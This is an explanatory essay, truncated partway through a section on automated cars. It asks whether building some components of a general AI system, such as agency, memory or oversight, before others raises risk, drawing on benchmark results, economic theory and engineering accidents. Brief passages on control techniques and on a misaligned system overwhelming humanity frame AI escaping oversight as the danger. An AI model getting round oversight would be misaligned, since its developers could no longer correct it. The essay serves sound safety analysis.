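# Risks from building some components of a general AI system before others, compared with finishing or pausing

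## What counts as part of a general AI system, and what are the choices?

A general AI system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. No single invention is likely to produce one. It needs a way to learn, goals, planning, memory, tools, computing power and a way for people to oversee it, and developers may make progress on some of these components much faster than on others. A system with only some of these components might be safer than a complete one, because people still have to do what the missing components would do. But it might be more dangerous than a complete system, or than no system at all, if developers build the powerful components before the ones that would keep them in check. Much the same can happen with safety work, the research and engineering that makes a system do what its makers intend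 and keeps its failures small.

The term AGI dates to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), and competing definitions have multiplied since. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) requires high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but not autonomy. The choice of definition determines which components count as missing. A highly capable system that acts only when asked is unfinished by Aguirre's definition but may be complete by that of Hendrycks and colleagues, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes them for not stating whether performance on request is enough.

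### The components

Most of the components appear in one experiment. In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well machines handle unfamiliar problems, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal.

That requires learning and a world model, which is an internal account of how things behave that is good enough to predict what an action will do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra reduced each game to compact rules in an improvised shorthand, including the position of every object and the required order of moves.

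In these games the model has to infer the goal, but in ordinary use a person supplies it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, for example, Mollick (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. Whatever the instruction, a model also has lasting tendencies from its training, which Burnell and colleagues call propensities, such as how readily it takes risks and how well its conduct fits human values.

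Mollick's test also illustrates planning and agency. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Agency is carrying out that sequence over many steps with little supervision, and a system that does this is an agent. Fable screened 22 ideas and picked a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects had funding. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the service's first issues and began to schedule the recurring work.

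In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra's memory was a set of notes that it carried from one move to the next. Continual learning is more demanding because it requires lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use. Notes do not change the underlying network, which stays as it was after training. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's view that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

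Tools let a model act on something outside itself. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of scaffolding. The standard version, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard version and 99.9% with OpenAI's. At the low reasoning effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The model was the same throughout, so no one can say what it can do without specifying the software around it. Burnell and colleagues conclude that evaluators should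 test whole systems, though they admit this has an awkward consequence, since by the same reasoning a person would become more intelligent when given a calculator.

Computing power is an input, while the other components are abilities or structures. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. Aguirre wants governments to put hard caps on computation, partly because enforcement looks feasible when so few companies make the specialised chips.

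Oversight covers whatever lets people see, check and stop what a system does. OpenAI normally adds an automatic review and a confirmation policy around Astra for users of its coding and office agents, and it reports that the model avoids unintended consequences better with its default protections on. Because these protections are separate from the model, a developer can leave them off, as OpenAI did to compare Astra fairly with rival models.

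### An uneven profile

AI abilities improve unevenly, so a system can perform at expert level on some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers call this jaggedness. Hendrycks and colleagues published the most detailed measurement of it in October 2025. They divided general intelligence into ten broad abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 would signify AGI.

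| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new experience. Its scores also varied within individual areas. In reasoning, for example, it earned the one point for planning but not the one point for adaptation. The adaptation test requires working out an unstated sorting rule solely from being told "right" or "wrong".

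Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers hide such gaps with workarounds, using a very long working memory in place of lasting storage and a search tool in place of reliable recall. These workarounds help, but the researchers judge that they are brittle, make a system seem more general than it is, and fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

The total itself is disputed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called a general intelligence, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a measure should require adequacy in every ability, because in people a severe deficit in one usually impairs overall functioning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, comparing a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part.

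The choice of average matters when considering the order in which components arrive. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory has an ordinary average of 90%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If memory rises to half marks, the ordinary average rises only to 95%, while the geometric mean rises from zero to about 93%. Real systems surely fall somewhere between these two patterns, but the closer they are to the geometric mean, the more reason there is to worry about an overhang, a stock of one component that cannot be fully used until another arrives.

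The website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile for late 2026 has to come from other tests. Adaptation has changed most. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on those instructionless games, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. Part of that last increase came from scaffolding, but the score under standard conditions was still 62.7%, about double the July record. With OpenAI's scaffolding, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

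In November, ARC Prize recorded scores above 97% on the same games for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Some other models still do much better on some tests than on others. In October, an updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 5.81% on the third.

Long-term memory is harder to judge. Astra's near-perfect run relied on saved notes and preserved reasoning, the kind of workaround Hendrycks and colleagues described, so it is weak evidence that a model can retain what it learns for several days.

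AI systems do much worse at whole jobs than at puzzles. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, delivered work as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks, which require gathering context and using tools. The top two models averaged 65%. A month later, after newer models had come out, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI but says it still lacks taste, judgement and the ability to notice its own faults.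 When asked to recreate a famous literature course, Fable produced an accurate but joyless website. It noticed none of the problems unaided, though it fixed each one within minutes of being told about it.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures this unevenness with a jaggedness index. It expresses a model's score on each task as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations, and caps extreme values. The index is the standard deviation of those distances, so it is zero when a model is the same distance above the human average on every task, or the same distance below it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a visual puzzle test, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average,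 and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are only enough for an illustration, but in this example the model became more even as it became stronger.

People disagree about whether a system with more even abilities is safer. Morris and colleagues give arguments for both sides and leave the question to future experiments. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and no common sense may pursue an objective without anticipating the consequences. But a system with deep gaps cannot carry out a complex plan alone and still needs people, which makes them less likely to lose control of it.

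### Three meanings of "partial"

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "partial", which people apply to quite different situations.

The most familiar kind of incomplete system is a deployed one that lacks some ability, such as GPT-5, which lacks long-term memory storage. Because the system is already in use, testers can check for the missing ability and track progress toward adding it.

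A published component poses a different problem. Suppose a laboratory works out how to make networks learn continually and publishes the method. There may be no new system yet, and the laboratory may never build one, but anyone who has the other parts can now add this one. The laboratory cannot control who does so or what precautions they take, and no one can withdraw the knowledge. Product testing cannot catch this danger because there is no product yet.

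A system can also be unfinished because its abilities have run ahead of the matching safety work, even if it has no gap in ability. Burnell and colleagues imagine a system in the top one per cent of people on all ten of their faculties, which include learning, memory, reasoning and planning. They treat its propensities as a further question that those tests do not settle. Such a system would count as complete on any scale of abilities, but it would still be badly unfinished if nobody had established what it tends to do or how to correct it.

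Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Current agents fail at most freelance projects, which is somewhat reassuring about deployed systems. But that is irrelevant to a published algorithm, and it offers little reassurance about safety work if the failures become less common faster than that work advances.

### Carrying on, finishing or pausing

Developers and governments have, broadly, a choice between carrying on with some parts, finishing the system, and pausing.

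Partial AI systems can result from a deliberate policy of continuing with only some components, or from drift. Aguirre advocates a policy of building powerful tools but not combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one machine until people know how to do so safely. With drift, developers build whichever component is easiest or most profitable next, and nobody chooses which one to leave out.

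A pause is a deliberate halt to specified kinds of AI development for a time, and its effect depends mostly on which kinds it covers. For example, a halt to large training runs would leave people free to improve scaffolding, memory and chips. A milder option is pacing, which sets the speed of development without stopping it. *Four Phases of AGI* combines several of these ideas. It proposes stopping short of the level at which a misaligned system would overwhelm humanity, using control techniques to raise that level, and going past it only when alignment has made considerable progress. Alignment here means giving systems goals and dispositions that their developers and the public would endorse.

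"Finish" is the most misleading of the three words because it can mean supplying the missing abilities together with the matching safety work, or supplying the abilities alone. Suppose one person argues that the world should finish building general AI rather than linger with half-built systems, and another replies that finishing would be a catastrophe. They may agree about every fact if the first has a well-understood and aligned system in mind and the second has the same machine without the understanding. Much of the dispute over whether partial progress is worse than completion has this form. "Finishing" should mean supplying both the abilities and the safety work, because completing the abilities alone is a different project with different risks.

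Clearing this up would not end all disagreement. Aguirre holds that many dangers, including war and the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if alignment were solved. The question of timing would also remain, because some risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition (state risk), and some arises once, when the world moves from one condition to another (step risk).

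Several of these positions are based on the idea of differential development, which means trying to speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that raise it. This differs from wanting slower progress in general, which itself conflates separate aims.

One aim is to change the order of events, for example so that reliable oversight of agents exists before very capable agents do. For this aim, capable agents in five years are no worse than capable agents in fifty if oversight would come first either way. Speeding up oversight also serves this aim as well as slowing down the agents.

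The other aim is to make progress more gradual, so that a technology advances in many small steps instead of a few large jumps. Small steps give people more warnings, and more time to work on a danger once they can see roughly what shape it has. (Delay has a third use, which is to give laws and institutions longer to develop whatever the technical order turns out to be.)

The two aims can conflict. Holding back one component until safety work is ready improves the order, but if the other components are built in the meantime, the eventual step may be larger. *Four Phases of AGI* reports that some people at OpenAI support the opposite policy because they want progress to be gradual. They would reach human-level systems early, so that society gets used to them and shortages of chips or electricity might slow the stages that follow.

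## How can adding one part raise risk when the whole would lower it?

The same part can raise or lower risk, depending on which other parts are already in place. Suppose a remote village has no heating, and each year there is a 1% chance that a cold spell kills many of its people. The villagers can install a boiler, a safety valve that releases steam when the pressure gets too high, or both. The boiler stands for a new ability, and the valve for the safety work that goes with it. The numbers are invented.

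| What the village has | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 1% |
| Safety valve alone | 1% |
| Boiler alone | 10% |
| Both | 0.5% |

A valve alone changes nothing because there is no steam to release. A boiler without a valve keeps the village warm but may explode. With both, the village is warm and explosions are rare, so it is safer than it was with neither.

The boiler's effect on risk therefore depends on the valve. It adds nine percentage points without a valve and removes half a point with one. If the effects of the two parts simply added up, the boiler would add nine points in either case, the village with both parts would face a 10% risk, and there would be no safety reason to finish.

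The villagers' annual risk of disaster ends up at 0.5% whichever part they install first, but the order affects their risk in the meantime. The annual risk is 1% with only the valve and 10% with only the boiler. If the second part takes five years to arrive, the chance of a disaster during the wait is about 5% if they start with the valve and 41% if they start with the boiler. This difference doesn't show up in a comparison of the starting point with the end point.

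The order also matters if the work stops partway. If the villagers stop after fitting the valve, they are no worse off than before, but if they stop after installing the boiler, they are in the worst position in the table unless they also put the boiler out. So someone can consistently oppose installing the boiler this year and yet be willing to rush to fit a valve if it were already running. If a valve will never be available, the village should go without heating.

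### Parts that make each other more useful

Economists call parts like these complements. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, define a group of activities as complements if doing more of some of them increases the return to doing more of the others. They write the condition as

f(x) − f(x∧y) ≤ f(x∨y) − f(y)

Here f is the value of a combination of activities, and x and y are any two combinations. The combination x∧y has the smaller amount of each activity from x and y, and x∨y has the larger amount. If x is the boiler alone and y is the valve alone, then x∧y is neither part and x∨y is both. The condition requires that adding the boiler does at least as much good with the valve as without it.

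The village meets this condition easily. If we count a fall in risk as a gain, the boiler is worth −9 points without the valve and +0.5 with it, a difference of 9.5. The valve is worth nothing without the boiler and 9.5 points with it. The two differences match because complementarity is always symmetric.

So the gain from making all the changes together is at least as large as the sum of the gains from making each one alone. The joint gain can be positive even when every separate gain is negative. Milgrom and Roberts used this to explain why firms outside Japan often failed when they copied single features of Japanese management, while some that adopted many features at roughly the same time succeeded. They concluded that taking only some features of a better system "may actually worsen performance".

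They also applied the idea to reform. People can seldom change everything at once, so they change one piece at a time, and performance may be much worse than at the start until the last piece is in place. The reformers may lose heart before then and abandon the plan. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change* describes the problem with the proverb "you can't cross a chasm in two steps" and offers managers a chart for deciding which practices to change first and how fast.

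But parts can be complements without creating a chasm. Suppose the valve alone cut the village's risk from 1% to 0.9%, the boiler alone cut it to 0.8%, and both together cut it to 0.5%. The parts would still be complements, because the joint gain of 0.5 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 0.1 and 0.2. Yet each step would make the village safer, whichever part was installed first. To show that a partial system is dangerous, one has to show that the part does harm on its own, not just that it works better with the other part.

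The table also allows only two settings for each part, present or absent. Milgrom and Roberts warn that reducing a choice to two points can leave out alternatives that would overturn the analysis. The villagers might start with a small, low-pressure boiler and a crude valve, then improve both together. If such small, matched steps are possible, there may be no dangerous intermediate stage.

Complementarity also provides some protection, because adding one part makes the missing part more valuable. The villagers have good reason to pay for a valve only once the boiler arrives. Milgrom and Roberts show that when people choose the best levels of complementary activities, an increase in one tends to lead to increases in the rest. This should shorten the dangerous period if the boiler's owners are also the people it would kill. If the owners live in the next valley, they have little reason to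 buy the valve, even though it is just as valuable to the village.

### When one condition is out of reach

Sometimes a missing part cannot be added, and it is then unclear whether the remaining parts are still worth having. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster addressed a general form of this problem in their 1956 theory of the second best. They proved that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer desirable, even where that is still possible.

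Their example was about tariffs, and Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises it. A small country makes one good and imports two others at fixed prices. With beer as the home product and coffee as one of the imports, the case runs as follows. Tariffs make people buy too much beer and too few imports, so the best policy is to have none. But suppose the coffee tariff has to stay. The best tariff on the other import then depends on what that import is:

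- If it is tea, which people drink in place of either beer or coffee, the best tariff is above zero but below the one on coffee. Tea without any tariff would draw buyers away from coffee, and they already buy too little coffee.
- If it is sugar, which people put in their coffee, the government should subsidise it, because cheaper sugar sells more coffee.
- If it is peanuts, which people eat with beer, the tariff should be even higher than the one on coffee, because dearer peanuts hold back the sale of beer.

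No tariff at all, the right answer in the ideal case, is wrong in all three.

The proof does not depend on anything special to trade, as Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out. It starts with a value F that depends on the amounts of n items, and a constraint G that limits how much of them one can have together. Let Fᵢ be the extra value from a little more of item i, and Gᵢ the extra strain that it puts on the constraint. At the best outcome, every item i satisfies

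Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which item i can replace item n with no loss of value, and the right side is the rate at which one can actually exchange them. If the two rates differed, some exchange would increase value, so the outcome would not be the best.

Suppose a constraint makes the two rates unequal for item 1, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1. Solving the problem again with this constraint multiplies the right side of every other condition by a correction factor, which reflects how a change in that condition's item affects the two rates for item 1. The factor equals 1, leaving the old condition unchanged, only if F and G are separable, which roughly means that the effect of one item does not depend on the amounts of the others.

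Critics have called separability a serious limit on the theorem. Lipsey accepts that two parts of an economy that do not affect each other raise no second-best problem, but says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. Such cases are probably rare in machines too, since engineers put parts together so that they will affect each other.

The theorem has other limits. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, notes that it is about ratios between items that trade off against each other. It does not show that getting close to an ideal is a bad policy. The village is not strictly a case of the theorem, because its parts are either present or absent, and the villagers do not give up any of the boiler to get a valve. But the example still illustrates the theorem's warning that a rule for the complete system may be a bad rule for an incomplete one.

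Schwarz also describes when it is best to get as close to the ideal as possible. Each feature has to be good in itself, its value can't depend on the other features, and more of it has to be better than less. Otherwise the option nearest the ideal may be a poor one. If the ideal setting of a dial is 7 and only settings below 6 are available, the best of those may be 2. Most parts of a machine fail the first condition. For example, people want a boiler only for its heat.

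This is easy to overlook because approximation so often works. Wiens imagines a patient whose doctor prescribes an ounce each of two medicines that strengthen each other. The patient asks whether taking less of one would cause trouble, and the doctor says that up to an ounce, more of either is always better than less. The patient knows a partial dose is safe because the doctor has looked into it. Wiens argues that the same reasoning can fail in problems that look very similar.

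In 1977 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed that when nobody knows how the parts interact, the default should be to keep following the ideal rule. Ng assumed that the damage from breaking a rule grows faster the further one departs from it, in which case a departure in the wrong direction does more harm than one in the right direction does good. Lipsey replies that damage need not grow in this way. In a version of the tariff example, the harm from a rising tariff eventually levels off, and Ng's advice is wrong if the fixed tariff is high enough.

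Lipsey (2012) argues in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* that the lesson of the original theorem is that the effect of any one change depends on its context. We therefore can't assume that each good part is an improvement, or that an incomplete system must be worse than none. Lipsey thinks piecemeal improvement is possible where people have a narrow aim and can measure the results, such as cutting a pollutant by a set amount at the lowest cost. Both bodies of theory show only that partial progress may be worse, and showing that it is worse requires facts about the particular parts.

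### State risk and step risk

The danger of a half-built system also depends on how long it stays half-built, so the distinction between state risk and step risk is useful here. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes some earlier mentions.

Asteroids are a typical state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. That is a reason to get out of the exposed condition soon. The size of a step risk, by contrast, does not generally depend on how long the change takes, so whether delay helps depends on what people do with the time.

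A partial system can involve both. People are exposed to its faults for as long as they live with it, and they still have to take the step of completing it. Safety work makes the step less dangerous but takes time, during which the state risk accumulates. If the hazard rate (the chance of a catastrophe each month, given that none has happened yet) is h, the wait is t months, and the step risk at the end of it is s, then

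chance of survival = (1 − h)ᵗ × (1 − s)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finishing today would carry a step risk of 20%, and that safety work halves this every year. Two years of work would bring it down to 5%. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.1% a month before the risky part exists and 1% a month afterward.

| Plan | Chance of surviving the wait | Step risk at the end | Overall chance of survival |
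|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Wait 24 months with the risky part already built | 78.6% | 5% | 74.6% |
| Wait 24 months before building the risky part | 97.6% | 5% | 92.7% |
| Wait 24 months before building it, and learn nothing | 97.6% | 20% | 78.1% |

Two years of good safety work give the best result in the table if people do the work beforehand, and the worst if they do it while living with the partial system. In the latter case, even work that removed the step risk entirely would have left the chance of survival at 78.6%, still below 80%.

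A short wait in the partial state can still help. Another month raises the overall chance of survival if it lowers the step risk by more than the risk it adds, which is the month's hazard multiplied by the chance of surviving the step. In the first month, the step risk falls by about 1.1 percentage points and the added risk is about 0.8, so waiting helps. The monthly reduction shrinks as the step risk falls, while the added risk stays roughly the same. The best wait is about five months, which gives a survival chance of just under 81%. By the end of the first year, the chance has dropped below 80% again and is lower than it would have been from finishing on the first day.

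Waiting before the risky part exists needs much less safety progress to be worthwhile than waiting afterwards. It beats finishing at once if it brings the step risk below about 18%, so two years of work have to remove only a tenth of that risk. Safety work that halved the risk every thirteen years would be enough. If nobody learns anything during the wait, it adds two points of risk with no benefit.

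The 92.7% figure is also optimistic, because it applies only if people can build the risky part and complete the system in a single step. If the risky part had to run for six months before the rest was ready, the chance of survival would be 87.3%.

Bostrom's view of AI resembles the early wait. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, he judges the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, so he does not welcome faster computer hardware. The guide also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the idea that something prevents almost all life from spreading across the universe. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future and is unrelated to AI, the ordinary dangers of waiting are greater than they seem.

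### What decides the matter

The comparison depends heavily on the monthly risk of catastrophe while the system is only partly built. With everything else unchanged, waiting two years with the risky part in place is safer than finishing at once if that risk is below about 0.7% a month, but more dangerous if it is 1%. Nobody can measure a risk that precisely when the catastrophe has never happened. People who agree about almost everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Published models of AI pacing are more elaborate, but they also need a value for this risk.

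The result also depends on how much of the safety work needs the partial system. Some work can begin early, such as writing standards or testing methods on weaker machines. Other work may require the partial system itself, since it is hard to find faults in a system that nobody has built. Suppose that the first year of work can come before the risky part and the second year cannot. Doing both years gives a survival chance of 83.2%, while stopping after the first year and finishing with a 10% step risk gives 88.9%. In this case the second year lowers the chance of survival, even though it halves the remaining step risk. Faster learning in the second year would not change this, because even removing the step risk entirely would give a survival chance of only 87.6%. The second year would be worth having only if the hazard were below about 0.45% a month.

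Finally, other people may be able to reuse the parts. The benefit of the early wait depends on nobody building the risky part for two years, which one developer's restraint does not guarantee. If someone else builds it after six months, the remaining 18 months pass at the higher hazard, and the chance of survival falls from 92.7% to 78.8%, slightly lower than if the first developer had finished at once.

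## What do unfinished and partly automated machines in other fields show?

Engineers have built and sold many unfinished or partly automated machines, and investigators have studied some of the accidents closely. These cases can't provide the missing estimate of monthly risk from a half-built AI system, but they show how a missing, removed or added part can make a machine dangerous. Some machines also became safer as soon as engineers added a single part.

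### A bridge at its weakest during construction

On 15 October 1970, two years into the construction of Melbourne's West Gate Bridge, a 112-metre span fell and killed 35 people. According to the engineering magazine Create, some of them were on their lunch break under the span.

The span was a steel box girder, a hollow beam of thin plates. A thin plate resists stretching well but buckles easily under compression, so it relies on the plates and stiffeners around it. The contractor had built the span in two halves, split lengthwise, and lifted each half onto the piers separately, planning to join them in the air. Until they were joined, neither half had the other's support.

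The halves differed in camber, the upward curve of the beam, by about 100 mm (Charrett 2009). The contractor tried to correct this by loading the span with concrete blocks, and their weight buckled the steel along the top. On the morning of the collapse, workers began removing bolts from a joint in that steel to flatten the buckle. According to OHS Reps' *West Gate Bridge Anniversary*, once about 16 bolts were loose, the plates slipped and jammed bolts in their holes, so an inspector suggested tightening them until they broke. The workers removed about 37 bolts in all, and the buckle shrank by more than two inches. The span fell at 11.50, less than three and a half hours after they had started.

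The Royal Commission, quoted by Museums Victoria, had no doubt that removing the bolts "precipitated the collapse". But Workplace Partners' *The West Gate Bridge Disaster* records that the commission also warned that blaming the bolts alone would be "entirely misleading". The commission traced the failure to poor design and the unusual method of erection. It found that the safety margins were too small during construction and would also have been too small in the finished bridge.

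The West Gate Bridge collapse only partly supports the idea that a dangerous half-built system should be finished quickly. The separate halves were more vulnerable than a joined span, but rushing to complete the original design would have put traffic on a weak bridge. Engineers strengthened the design before the bridge opened in 1978. They had reason to distrust steel box girder bridges in general, because five failed between 1969 and 1973, including one in Wales four months before West Gate, according to Monash Lens' *Remembering the West Gate Bridge collapse 50 years on* (2020).

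### Safeguards removed too soon

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents. The standard account is therefore *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which Leveson and Turner pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

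An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running when its parts are in the wrong position. Its computer only made the machine more convenient to use. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and chose not to include all of the Therac-20's hardware protections.

One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from an older machine. Several tasks in the program could read and change the same memory without proper coordination, so the result sometimes depended on timing. An operator who corrected a typing mistake quickly enough could leave the machine set up partly for one treatment and partly for another.

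The Therac-20 had related software faults, but nobody discovered them until after the Therac-25 accidents, because its interlocks had prevented any injuries. The Therac-20's good safety record was evidence that its software and interlocks were safe together, but poor evidence that the software was safe alone.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without justification. When clinics in Yakima, Washington, and Tyler, Texas, reported possible overdoses in early 1986, the company replied that an overdose was impossible. A second patient in Tyler received an overdose three weeks after the first accident there.

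The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner note that this protects patients against a wide range of hardware and software faults. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use, so those backups are not independent of the software.

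Uber's self-driving division made a similar exchange, but knew that its system was unfinished. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

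| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
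| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its past movement, but it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no warning when the delay began.

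The Volvo had its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber set both to switch off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

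This left the operator as the main safeguard, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

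When Uber resumed testing that December, it left the Volvo systems on. Its engineers had moved their own radars to another frequency and worked out which braking command should take priority. Uber could therefore have kept the old safeguard while developing the new one, but it put the cars on public roads before doing this work.

### Old assumptions in a new machine

In both cases a safeguard disappeared. A part can also cause trouble when engineers leave it unchanged but change the machine around it.

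Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to the units that measured the rocket's position and motion. Their software came from Ariane 4. One routine was useful only before lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers left the routine in place.

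The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could not hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never grew that large. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after lift-off the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart. Nobody had tested the units against a simulated Ariane 5 flight path.

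Boeing added a new automated component to the 737 MAX while keeping many old assumptions. It had fitted larger engines to a long-established design, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. An early version needed signals from both the wing's angle to the airflow and the force of the manoeuvre, and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the force condition. After these changes, a single faulty angle sensor could activate it repeatedly.

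Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a familiar kind of tail fault and correct it within seconds. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes a simulator session in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off MCAS on two airliners. Both crashed, killing 346 people. The revised system compares readings from two sensors and acts only once per event, and pilots can overpower it.

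MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was at first limited in scope and effect. Boeing expanded it step by step without reconsidering the assumptions that had made the first version acceptable.

### Partly and fully automated cars

The pilots of the 737 MAX and the operator in Tempe were both supposed to step in when automation failed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do this badly. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to include the rarest and hardest tasks. Operators lose practice at ordinary control, then have to take over when something unusual is happening. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. A very reliable system may therefore need the best-trained operators,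 because they seldom get to practise.

If Bainbridge is right, safety may get worse as automation grows, then recover once the machine no longer needs a human to take over when it fails. Data from cars allow a partial test of this.

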